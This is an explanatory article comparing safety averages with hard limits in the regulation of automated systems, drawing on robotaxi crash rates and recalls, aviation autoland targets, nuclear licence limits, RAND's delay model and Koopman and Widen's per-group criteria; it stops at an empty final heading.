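# Average safety performance versus hard limits in automated control of high-stakes systems

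## What a safety average measures and what a hard limit does

In automated control, a machine senses the state of a physical process and acts on it without a person making each adjustment. A household thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. Machines also control systems in which a mistake can kill. Automated underground trains date from the 1960s. Automatic devices shut down nuclear reactors, flight software keeps airliners from tipping too far, and since 2020 passengers in some American cities have been able to hail driverless cars.

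Some automated systems have fewer accidents than people doing the same work. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. Yet in November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. These facts are compatible because they reflect different ideas of what makes a machine safe. The crash rate is an average, while the freeway ban is a limit that stays in place even if the average elsewhere is good.

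### Safety averages

A safety average is harm, or the number of accidents, divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity over which the harm is counted, measured in miles for cars, flight hours for aircraft and reactor-years for power stations (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). If a woman drives 20,000 miles a year and dents her car twice in five years, while her neighbour drives 2,000 miles a year and dents his once, he has fewer dents in total but five times as many per mile.

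Accident counts for a growing fleet also need to be adjusted for miles driven. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while crashes per million miles were falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

A safety average depends on what the harm is divided by and what counts as harm. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives accidents per million flights, so a one-hour flight and a twelve-hour ocean crossing count the same. This makes sense if the danger lies mostly in takeoff and landing, but less sense if it builds up with time in the air. The report also gives separate rates for fatal accidents and for hull losses, meaning aircraft damaged beyond repair. An accident that destroys an aircraft but kills no one raises only the second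 rate.

An average also needs a baseline for comparison. The human baseline is the accident rate of the people the machine is compared with, and it varies a good deal. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body, puts road deaths at one per 74 million miles driven in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A robotaxi fleet with one death per 100 million miles would therefore have a lower death rate than American drivers but a higher one than British drivers. Authorities often use a threshold called positive risk balance, which requires that automation cause no more harm overall than the people it replaces. The ITF report notes that this idea is easy to explain but hard to apply, because someone must first decide which drivers, cars and roads make up the baseline.

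A violation that hurts nobody improves a safety average such as injuries per mile. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus and no child is crossing, the trip adds miles but no injuries. An opinion article on Streetsblog, an American site that covers street safety and transport, criticizes crash statistics for leaving out cars that pass school buses or get in the way of ambulances. If the cars kept passing stopped buses, the average would eventually reflect the danger, but only after some children had been injured.

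### Hard limits

A hard limit is a condition that an automated system must meet in every case, and that good results elsewhere cannot offset. For example, all 50 US states require drivers to halt for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A driver who has stopped for 999 buses must still stop for the next one. Federal regulators widened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses, and the behaviour led to a recall the same month. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the company responded by pointing to its fivefold reduction in injury crashes. That figure may well have been right, but it measured average safety, and the regulators were asking about a hard limit.

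The word "hard" describes how people apply a limit, and many hard limits come from an ordinary calculation of risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a plant whose safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. That figure then becomes a limit in the plant's operating licence. The plant may not run at 1,330, even if an engineer could show that this pressure would do no damage on a particular day. The owner can apply to amend the licence, with a new analysis to support the change, but a year of good safety performance does not allow the plant to exceed the limit.

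### Four kinds of limit

A hard limit can bound a physical quantity, restrict what the automation may do or the conditions in which it may operate, or reserve some decisions for a person.

Nuclear regulation has the most developed limits on physical quantities. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the section of the US federal code on what a reactor licence must contain, defines safety limits as bounds on the process variables that matter for keeping radioactive material behind its barriers. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down. There is usually also a setting at which an automatic protective device activates. The plant's designers must choose this setting so that the device corrects the problem before the variable reaches the safety limit. Part 53 of the eCFR, a newer US rule for reactors, also requires fixed operating limits.

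Software on the Airbus A350, in its normal mode, prevents the nose from rising more than 30 degrees or dropping more than 15, and prevents the aircraft from rolling more than 67 degrees to either side. These hard limits are an example of envelope protection, in which flight software keeps an aircraft within a set range of speed, angle or load. The US Federal Aviation Administration thought the protection could itself be dangerous. Its *Special Conditions* (2013) proposed that the software must not keep pilots from the pitch angles they need in an emergency, or from rolling up to 66 degrees with the flaps up, one degree short of the software's limit. A level turn at 66 degrees presses everyone on board into their seats with about two and a half times their weight.

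The regulator also did not assume that the software would always keep the aircraft within its limits. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for a later model, the A321neo XLR, account for manoeuvres and rough air that carry the aircraft past a protected boundary, and require that the protection not hinder recovery. They also note that pilots can override such protections on some designs but not on others, so a limit that binds the automation may not bind the crew.

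Limits on what the automation may do, such as the duty to stop for a school bus, are rules of conduct. They are harder to build into a machine than a pressure limit because a gauge reads pressure directly, whereas a car has to recognise a bus, notice that its lights are flashing and work out that the rule applies. The Streetsblog article proposes another limit of this type, on the staff who help stuck robotaxis remotely. It would require a defined list of their powers, a log of each use and a quick way to withdraw their authority if something goes wrong.

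A limit can restrict the conditions in which someone may drive, as when many American states forbid newly licensed teenagers to drive late at night. The equivalent for automated vehicles is the operating domain, which is the places, weather and other conditions in which a system is approved to work. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) shrank Waymo's operating domain on 11 November 2026 when it banned the company's robotaxis from freeways and called them an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Three robotaxis had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and the company had already taken corrective action.

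Waymo answered that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, but a safety average counts those trips as safe miles. The company's average also could not settle the matter because the human figures Waymo uses for comparison leave out freeways, so they bear only indirectly on how the cars behave there. The DMV did not restrict the service on surface streets, and it will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. More safe miles in Phoenix would not meet that condition, which requires evidence about construction zones and emergency vehicles.

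A reactor's licence also limits the conditions under which the plant may run. It sets a minimum performance level for each listed item of equipment. If an item falls below its minimum, the operator must shut down the reactor or take a remedy that the licence permits.

The remaining kind of hard limit reserves a decision for a person. Many gas boilers shut off after a fault and stay off until somebody presses a reset button. An automatic device may shut down a nuclear reactor on its own, but if the plant has exceeded a safety limit, nobody may restart the reactor under the eCFR rule until the Commission authorises it. The plant's owner must also find the cause and record it.

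### 100, 20 and 5,000 deaths

An invented case with round numbers makes it easier to see how averages and limits come apart. Suppose that the human operators of some system cause 100 deaths a year, and that a machine could take over from them. In ordinary running the machine would cause 20 deaths a year. In any given year there is also a 1% chance of an event that kills 5,000 people. The expected toll, the figure to which the yearly deaths would settle over a very long time, is

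20 + (0.01 × 5,000) = 70 deaths a year.

The machine therefore saves an average of 30 lives a year. It keeps its advantage until the yearly chance of the large event reaches 1.6%, when its average yearly deaths would be 20 + (0.016 × 5,000) = 100.

If the system runs for ten years, it has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of avoiding the large event. In that case, it would average 20 deaths a year, a fifth of the human toll. In nearly all the remaining cases, the event happens once and the average is 520 deaths a year. No ten-year record would average 70, the figure the decision is supposed to be based on.

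Arguments about automation often confuse two questions. One is whether the average is the right test. Even if everyone knew the 1% for certain and agreed on 70 expected deaths a year against 100, a critic could still hold that 5,000 deaths on one day are worse than the same number spread over a century, because they might empty a town. Participants at the roundtable behind the ITF report similarly suggested that people might be less tolerant of flawed AI on railways than on roads, since one derailment can do much more damage than one car crash. A critic could also ask who the 70 are. The report predicts strong resistance to automated cars that cut total deaths if most of the people they still killed were children or emergency responders. But keeping the human operators means 30 more deaths a year in expectation, and those deaths are no less bad for the victims because they happen a few at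 a time.

The record of deaths is also weak evidence of the average. A worse machine might perform identically in ordinary running but have a 3% yearly chance of the large event. Its expected toll would be 170 deaths a year, far above the human figure. It would still have about a 74% chance of getting through ten years without the event, and its record would then show the same 20 deaths a year. Ten years without the event therefore do little to distinguish a machine that saves 30 lives a year on average from one that causes 70 more deaths a year than human control. Even someone who accepts the average as the only test has to estimate the 1% chance from something other than the count of deaths.

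The supersonic airliner Concorde had a clean safety record that hid a danger, though the danger lay in its tyres and fuel tanks, not in automated control. It entered service in January 1976 and flew for more than 24 years without a passenger death. On 25 July 2000, one crashed outside Paris and killed 113 people. CBS News' *Concorde Has Good Safety Record*, published that week, reported that it had ranked among the world's safest planes until the crash. French investigators blamed a burst tyre that threw rubber against a fuel tank (a former Concorde chief pilot, among others, puts more weight on maintenance and crew errors). They also counted 57 earlier incidents of tyre failure, which were evidence of a danger that the record of deaths did not show. In one of these, at Washington in 1979, debris went through three fuel tanks.

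Four views on how averages and limits should count recur in these debates. People who judge by the average would install the invented machine, provided the 1% figure is sound, because 70 deaths a year are fewer than 100. People who judge by person and situation would first ask who bears the danger and when, and would reject the machine if it made any group, or any recognisable kind of situation, less safe than under the human operators. Defenders of fixed limits would keep the machine out of service until its makers had eliminated the possibility of the event that kills 5,000, even if that meant 30 more deaths a year in the meantime. People who hold the fourth view would let a learned controller, software that has acquired its behaviour from data, run the process inside fixed limits, with a separate, simpler system to overrule it near the danger. If that cut the yearly chance of the large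 event from 1% to 0.1%, the expected toll would fall to 25 deaths a year.

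## The case for judging automation by its average

People who judge automation by its safety average hold that a death prevented counts as much as a death caused, since a pedestrian killed by a robotaxi loses no more than one killed by a drunk driver. They conclude that regulators should allow automation if it lowers the number of deaths, and that those who hold it back share the blame for the deaths human operators go on causing. Mark Rosekind, then the chief US road safety regulator, argued along these lines in 2016. In remarks that appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), he pointed to the 35,200 people who had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars.

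The people who die because of a delay are hard to identify. *The Slow Approval of Self-Driving Cars Is Costing Lives*, an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason, draws a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. The agency faces bad headlines and inquiries in Congress if it approves a harmful drug, but if it takes years to approve a good one, patients die without knowing why they could not have it. Officials therefore have a reason to go slowly even when speed would save more lives. This plausibly explains why a regulator might be too cautious, but finding out whether one is requires counting both the lives lost to delay and the lives lost to hasty approval.

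### The RAND study

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research institute RAND, attempted that count for cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy that allows sales of automated cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that delay sales until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model estimates road deaths in each future year with and without automated cars. Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in its documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. The user supplies those figures, along with the growth in travel, the future safety of ordinary cars, whether owners can upgrade older automated cars, and whether automation leads people to travel more. The effect on travel matters because total deaths can rise even when average safety per mile improves.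 If deaths per mile fell by 10% and people drove 20% more, total deaths would rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

RAND illustrates the model with two scenarios. In one, automated cars go on sale in the United States in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale only in 2040. Buyers trust these cars sooner, so the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

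Kalra and Groves ran 500 such scenarios. The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all of them over 15 years, and in every combination of conditions they explored over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Waiting came close to matching it only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which the researchers thought implausible. Kalra disclosed that her husband was president of a robotics start-up developing automated vehicles and had worked on Google's driverless car. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the study. The model's inputs are public, so a sceptic can substitute less favourable ones.

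### The arithmetic of delay

A much simpler sum gives the cost of a delay:

lives lost = yearly toll × share automated × risk reduction × years of delay.

Suppose 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year, roughly the American toll. Automated cars could take over 10% of the miles and would halve the risk on each, but regulators keep them off the roads for five years. The delay results in 40,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 5 = 10,000 additional deaths.

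Automated systems often do only a tiny share of the work when people argue about whether to allow them. A fleet that drives 300 million miles a year covers about 0.01% of the more than three trillion miles that Americans drive. Even if its cars never killed anyone, keeping them off the road for a year would lead to only about four more deaths. The large estimates of lives lost to delay depend on the fleet growing. If adoption is pushed back by 20 years, the loss by 2070 is roughly the number of lives the cars would have saved in the 20 years before 2070, when they are most common. Using the 37,000 road deaths of 2016 and the late figures from RAND's early scenario, that is 37,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 20, or about 530,000 lives. The gap between RAND's two scenarios is 520,000. The close match is partly luck, because the RAND model also allows for growing traffic and faster adoption of the later cars.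 But it shows that most of the lives at stake in a 2020 launch are those of people who would die in the 2050s and 2060s, so the estimate depends on guesses about how people will travel then.

The risk reduction depends on whose driving the machine replaces. The average for human drivers includes drunk, exhausted and reckless people. If the first buyers of automated cars are 20% safer than average, a car that is 10% safer than average raises their risk by an eighth (0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125), and delaying its release saves lives.

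### Learning on the road, and the danger of a backlash

The RAND argument relies heavily on the idea that putting more cars on the road early makes them improve faster, because the software learns from experience of different roads and weather. Kalra had gone further in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), suggesting that cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives overall if using them made them better sooner. She also cautioned that if the threshold were set at the human average, manufacturers might make their cars only as safe as the law required.

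Events since then suggest that automated cars can improve without mass use. In 2020, nobody could buy the car described in RAND's early scenario. Even cars that drive themselves in specified conditions, with a person ready to take over, remain very rare, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. Yet Waymo, whose fleet covers a tiny share of American miles, reports about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than its human baseline. On that measure, a company has passed the 75% threshold without the widespread use that Kalra and Groves thought necessary. Waymo did have permission to carry passengers on public streets, and a complete ban would have prevented it from gaining that experience. So the evidence favours gradual deployment in a limited operating domain over selling barely better cars to everyone. It also makes the case for the average-based view stronger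 than it was when RAND argued for it in 2017, because holding back a car that is already 80% safer until it is 90% safer leads to far more deaths per mile than holding back one that is 10% safer.

Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right safety threshold for deployment probably lay between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. As a rough test of how much this risk matters, suppose that, in the RAND scenarios, a launch in 2020 saves 1.1 million lives if all goes well but none if a backlash keeps automated cars off the road until 2070, while a launch in 2040 is certain to save 580,000. The early launch still saves more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeds about 47%. This comparison favours waiting, since a backlash could also follow a late launch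 and might not last for decades.

One real backlash fell mainly on a single company. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after a human driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, another robotaxi company, continued to expand. A crash that killed dozens of people might have had a wider effect, but the Cruise case suggests that the public and regulators can distinguish between companies.

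### A duty to automate

If a better average safety record is a reason to permit a machine, it may also be a reason to require one. In *The Case for Automation Rights*, Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues for both a right to demand AI and a duty to deploy it where it outperforms people. She finds it paradoxical that lawmakers insist more on human involvement as the stakes rise, even where evidence suggests that the machine would be safer. She attributes this partly to a preference for the status quo, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and distrust of anything artificial. Her examples include automated vehicles, medical diagnosis and decisions about child welfare.

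Lobel compares machines and humans on accident rates, cost, equality, privacy, how easily people can trace errors, and who is liable for them. A machine with the lowest accident rate could therefore still be the worse choice. Her account of bias is less convincing where the evidence is thin. A hospital that declines a diagnostic system because nobody has tested it on patients like its own is being sensible, regardless of how its staff feel about computers.

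Requiring automation also takes better evidence than permitting it. If a regulator permits a machine that turns out to be worse than people, some hospitals or drivers will have declined it, and comparing their results with those of users will help expose the mistake. If the law requires the machine everywhere, that comparison is no longer possible, and people lose practice at the task. Lobel would confine mandates to areas where AI consistently outperforms humans, a standard that doesn't specify how long or in how many places it must do so.

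Brian Williamson, an economics-trained consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, makes a milder request, that regulators apply the same safety standards whether a machine or a person does the work. He argues that extra rules for AI will cause deaths by delaying its use. He cites a finding that an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raises the risk of death by 17%, and a twelve-week delay by 26%. These figures support faster approval of AI only where the AI would shorten the wait for surgery. Williamson also accepts that an automated driver, like a new human one, might start with a licence that restricts when and where it may drive. Judging automation by its average is compatible with such a restriction while evidence is still coming in, provided that regulators can lift it if the results are good.

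### One fatal accident in ten million landings

British aviation authorities began setting numerical targets for automation around 1960. Fog regularly closed British airports, and engineers at the government's Blind Landing Experimental Unit had built a system that could land an aircraft without the pilot seeing the runway. *Breaking through the 10^6 barrier* (Howard, 1992) cites a March 1960 paper on how reliable the equipment would need to be, which Howard and G. S. Bishop wrote for a committee of the Air Registration Board, the body that set British airworthiness rules. The Board issued its own requirements in November 1961, which *Reliability, safety and civil aviation* (Tait, 1994) lists as Paper 367.

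The target was a risk of less than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, according to Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10*. Lumsden worked as a scientist at the experimental unit from 1966 to 1974.

Earlier rules specified what designers had to build. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. Automatic landing equipment had too many interacting parts for such rules, so the authorities instead specified a level of safety and left designers to show, through analysis and tests, that they had reached it.

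The manufacturer Elliott Brothers used two autopilots for the VC10 airliner, each with its own monitoring equipment. If the monitor found a discrepancy in the autopilot that was flying the aircraft, it disconnected that autopilot and the other took over. The designers gave the two separate circuits and power supplies to reduce the risk of one fault disabling both, known as a common-cause failure. But the second autopilot was often slightly out of step with the first, and the jolt of the changeover made it disconnect as well. Unnecessary disconnections never became rare enough for landings in the worst visibility, and British Airways gave up the system in 1973. The VC10 mostly flew to places with little fog, and Lumsden thinks the resulting low use of the system was almost certainly one of the main reasons for giving it up.

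The target was also far stricter than a good test record could verify. By December 1962 the experimental unit's system had made over 10,000 safe landings, the aviation minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1962), but that was a thousandth of the number in the target. The government still planned to start passenger service in good visibility, partly to win pilots' confidence (Hansard, 1965). An airliner that could not land in fog could usually divert to another airport, so delaying automatic landing mostly meant lost time for passengers and lost money for airlines. When people cannot buy an automated car, by contrast, they drive themselves and sometimes crash.

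Later aviation targets drew on the accident record. Vincent reconstructs the reasoning of the 1970s, when the world's aircraft had about four accidents per million flying hours. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, the rate from system failures was four per ten million hours, and the authorities set a target of less than one per ten million. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and allowed each of them a rate of one per billion hours. Like a positive risk balance, this approach started from the rule that new aircraft must not increase the risk from system failures, but it then required an improvement. Current European rules combine numerical limits with fixed conditions. Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), one type of automatic landing system may lose its landing capability close to the ground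 no more than once in a thousand approaches, and it must detect and neutralise all but extremely remote failures before they significantly disturb the flight.

### What the average has to include

Serious defenders of judging automation by its average accept that the average must be measured. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted method for telling whether a self-driving car was safer than a human driver, and she had calculated that proving this through driving alone would take 275 million miles without a death. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* found that manufacturers still disagreed about design standards and that their varied approaches made uniform evaluation difficult. According to Carrier Management, the only national database of US self-driving crashes exists primarily to track defects and enforce recalls.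 A list of crashes may be enough for that purpose, but calculating a safety average also requires reliable figures for miles driven.

The average must also cover disasters that have not happened yet. Kalra and Groves do not list the chance of a single fault striking thousands of cars at once among their model's inputs. Someone who judges by the average has to add it, just as the calculation for the invented machine included a 1% chance of 5,000 deaths. RAND's two scenarios for cars differ by 520,000 lives, or about 10,000 a year over 50 years, so an event with a 1% yearly chance would have to kill around a million people to cancel out the difference. By contrast, a nuclear reactor kills almost nobody in ordinary operation, and nearly all of its expected deaths come from severe accidents that most plants never have.

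## The case for requiring safety for each group and in each situation

Even a correct average doesn't show who dies or how. Suppose automated cars halved a country's road deaths, but everyone they still killed was a child getting on or off a school bus. Engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen use this hypothetical case in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) to argue that fewer total deaths are necessary but not sufficient. They want automated cars to meet several conditions at once, so that a good result on one cannot make up for failing another.

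### Koopman and Widen's criteria

Koopman and Widen start with a positive risk balance but insist on comparing like with like. Suppose that over some distance the average car on the road has 100 crashes. A new car with automatic emergency braking has 80 when a person drives it and 90 when its computer does. The maker can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than average, although switching on the computer driver raises the new car's crashes by an eighth. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall of early adopters of one automated driving feature, whose adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off. People who judge by the average can accept this criticism too, since buyers could have automatic braking without the computer driver, which would mean fewer crashes on average.

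The next condition, on risk transfer, is harder for supporters of an average standard to accept. Koopman and Widen oppose shifting danger onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians, children, road workers and people with disabilities, even if total harm falls. They also oppose shifting it from future road users to present ones. That counts against Kalra's suggestion about deploying cars slightly worse than human drivers, because the people who died while the software improved would not be the people it later saved.

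A computer driver must also not be negligent, meaning it must not drive in ways that would count as careless or reckless in a person. A good safety record would not excuse negligence, just as it does not excuse a person who runs a red light while drunk. Tesla had to recall cars whose software rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen would object to such software even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall. They would also count it against a robotaxi fleet if other drivers ran into the back of its cars twice as often as they did human-driven cars, whoever was legally at fault.

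Koopman and Widen also want manufacturers to follow the industry's own safety standards, which American law does not require. These standards call for a systematic search for hazards before release, so following them provides some evidence of safety in the years before vehicles have driven enough miles to measure a death rate.

Their condition on unreasonable risk applies to each behaviour separately. American regulators typically order a recall because of a particular defect, not because a model crashes more than others. Legislators also make demands about particular situations. In July 2026, after dozens of Waymo cars caused an hours-long traffic jam in San Francisco, Congressman Kevin Mullin announced a bill on emergencies. KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026) reported that the bill would require a 24-hour hotline for officials and a way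 for them to ask companies to keep cars out of an area.

The last condition is fairness, which includes where companies test unfinished cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported took place around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. The Tenderloin has some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country, which weakens this evidence, because robotaxis would meet more fire engines there even if they drove equally well everywhere. Koopman and Widen mention the frequent calls, but think companies should have taken them as a reason to test elsewhere.

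### Safety as a set of constraints

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as a combination of how likely and how severe a harm is. In their second paper, Koopman and Widen propose instead that a system is acceptably safe if it meets all its safety constraints, and that its makers must show this with a structured argument backed by evidence. A constraint can be a limit on total risk, a limit on one pattern of risk, or a rule that has little to do with measured risk.

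In simplified form, judging by the average requires only that an automated car have a lower expected harm than the human drivers it replaces. Koopman and Widen would also require that its expected harm to each vulnerable group be no greater than that from human drivers, and that it follow rules of conduct such as stopping at stop signs.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman compares this with the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means choosing an option that meets every threshold instead of seeking the highest score on one measure. Once a car meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until a better one comes along. He therefore agrees with RAND that waiting for near-perfection is a mistake, but disagrees about what a car must do before it is released.

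### Half the deaths, but twice as many pedestrians

About 7,500 of the roughly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year are pedestrians. Koopman and Widen imagine automation that halves total deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians who die. With the American figures, the yearly toll would change like this:

| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7,500 | 15,000 |
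| Everyone else | 32,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The average American's yearly risk of dying on the road would fall from about 12 in 100,000 to 6. But for someone who walks an average amount and never gets into a car, the risk would rise from 2.2 in 100,000 to 4.4. People who cannot afford a car or a robotaxi could fairly object that they face twice the danger so that others can travel more safely. A commuter who drives to work and walks at lunchtime has a weaker complaint, because her overall risk would fall.

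A defender of the average would reply that people who did not know whether they would be pedestrians or riders would all choose the automated cars. Rejecting the cars would save 7,500 pedestrians but result in 27,500 other deaths. Anyone who rejects them is treating one pedestrian's death as at least as bad as 3.7 other deaths. Koopman dislikes such weights because they let safety gains for one group outweigh losses for another. But if the only choice is to accept or reject the cars, a fixed limit also implies a weight.

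There are usually other choices. Suppose that slowing the cars near pedestrians brought pedestrian deaths back to 7,500 but caused enough extra rear-end crashes to raise other deaths to 6,000. The total would be 13,500, and the result would be better both for pedestrians and on average. A limit on harm to each group gives the manufacturer a strong reason to look for such a change. If no change works, Koopman would accept saving somewhat fewer lives at first to meet the other constraints, and improve the total later. That is easier to defend if the improvement takes one year than if it takes twenty.

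A more general objection is that most safety measures redistribute some risk. Front airbags, which spread through American cars in the 1990s, saved many adults but killed some children in low-speed crashes they could have survived. A strict ban on making any group less safe would have kept airbags out of cars. Instead, regulators let manufacturers make airbags inflate less forcefully, safety campaigns told parents to put children in the back seat, and far fewer children died.

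Koopman and Widen's 2024 wording rules out any net transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups, which would have counted against the early airbags. Koopman's later version answers the objection better because it rules out only a "substantive increase" in risk to an identifiable group. It allows a small increase while engineers work to reduce it, but still excludes the doubling of pedestrian deaths. Regulators would decide how large an increase is substantive.

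### Gain and Guard

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded in 2014 by people whose relatives had been killed or badly hurt in traffic crashes, put numbers on these ideas. *Safety First, Always* proposes a "Gain & Guard Rule" that automated cars would have to meet before full commercial deployment. Under Gain, their rates of deaths, injuries and crashes must be at most a tenth of human drivers' rates, on average across all the operating domains where they are approved. Under Guard, their rates must not be higher than human drivers' in any single domain. Koopman was one of the contributors, according to the group's *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026).

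Guard adds to Gain only in domains that account for less than a tenth of human crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the miles that a fleet drives. Gain would then allow the fleet ten. If people would have had 20 of their crashes on icy roads, a fleet that did worse than people on ice would already have broken Gain. If they would have had only four there, the fleet could have eight on ice and two everywhere else, which would satisfy Gain but break Guard. The domains where Guard matters are also the ones with the fewest crashes to count.

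Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework and endorses it, sees measurement as its main weakness. He warns in *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026) that a single incident in a small domain could disqualify a good system everywhere. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its cars have about a 6.5% chance of an injury crash in 100,000 miles. One such crash would put the rate in a domain of that size at ten per million, far above the human rate of 3.77. If regulators divided Waymo's territory into 20 such domains, the company would have a 74% chance of failing Guard in at least one through bad luck alone.

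Miller suggests that states agree on a common list of domains and a minimum amount of data for each. He would also judge safety in each domain by injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations, since deaths are too rare to measure it well. A separate scheme already in the framework would let regulators review, suspend or revoke a company's permission if its cars kept breaking traffic laws, even without a crash.

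Guard also protects situations rather than groups of people. In every domain, cars could halve total deaths but double pedestrian deaths and still pass Guard. Gain does more for pedestrians. A tenfold improvement would leave at most 4,000 deaths a year in the United States, so fewer pedestrians would die than now even if every victim were on foot. A small group such as road workers could still be worse off. The framework partly addresses this by requiring cars to detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device.

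Miller argues that the tenfold standard is realistic because Waymo already meets it. He cites 94% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. On these figures, however, Waymo would not yet qualify for full deployment, because the rule requires a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes. The 94% reduction is about 17-fold, but the 82% reduction is only 5.6-fold.

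The framework would let such a company run supervised pilots in the meantime, with suggested thresholds of twice and four times human safety. The number of lives lost to the wait would depend on how large the pilots could grow. If the rule kept cars with 80% fewer deaths from taking over a tenth of American driving, each year of delay would mean about 40,000 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 3,200 additional deaths. The group still wants the standard to rise over time towards a hundredfold improvement, as its policy counsel Marco Conner writes in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*.

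### The careful and competent driver

British law compares an automated car with a good driver instead of the average one. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The quoted phrase comes from the legal test of whether a person is driving safely. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) consults on ten draft principles, which mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The draft calls for any comparison with human drivers to use sober, attentive and law-abiding ones, which makes the baseline harder to beat.

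The government considered a numerical target but left it out. Ministers must decide whether to authorise a car before it has driven enough miles in Britain to give a statistically meaningful crash rate. Examiners can test behaviour in advance, but the behavioural standard is vague. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more precise one for automated lane-keeping, which requires the skill of a driver who could enter training as a driving examiner.

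Behaviour tests and crash rates catch different faults. A behaviour test catches a car that runs a red light on an empty street, but a car that drives impeccably in every test may still have a rare defect that only a crash rate would eventually expose. Miller objects that the careful and competent standard sounds reasonable only until one remembers how many people human drivers kill. This is a better argument against using the average driver as the baseline than against using the careful one. Still, drunk drivers are involved in only about 30% of American road deaths, so excluding them would make the baseline at most about 1.4 times safer than average, far less than ten times.

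The British draft is weaker on risk transfer than the policy behind it. The government says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, but under the draft principle, cars need only avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk" to a group. A doubling of pedestrian deaths would surely be disproportionate, but it is unclear whether a 5% rise would be. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

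The United Nations rules use nearly the same test. An automated car must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027. Some countries, including Canada, must first write the rules into their own law (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

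### Judging crash by crash

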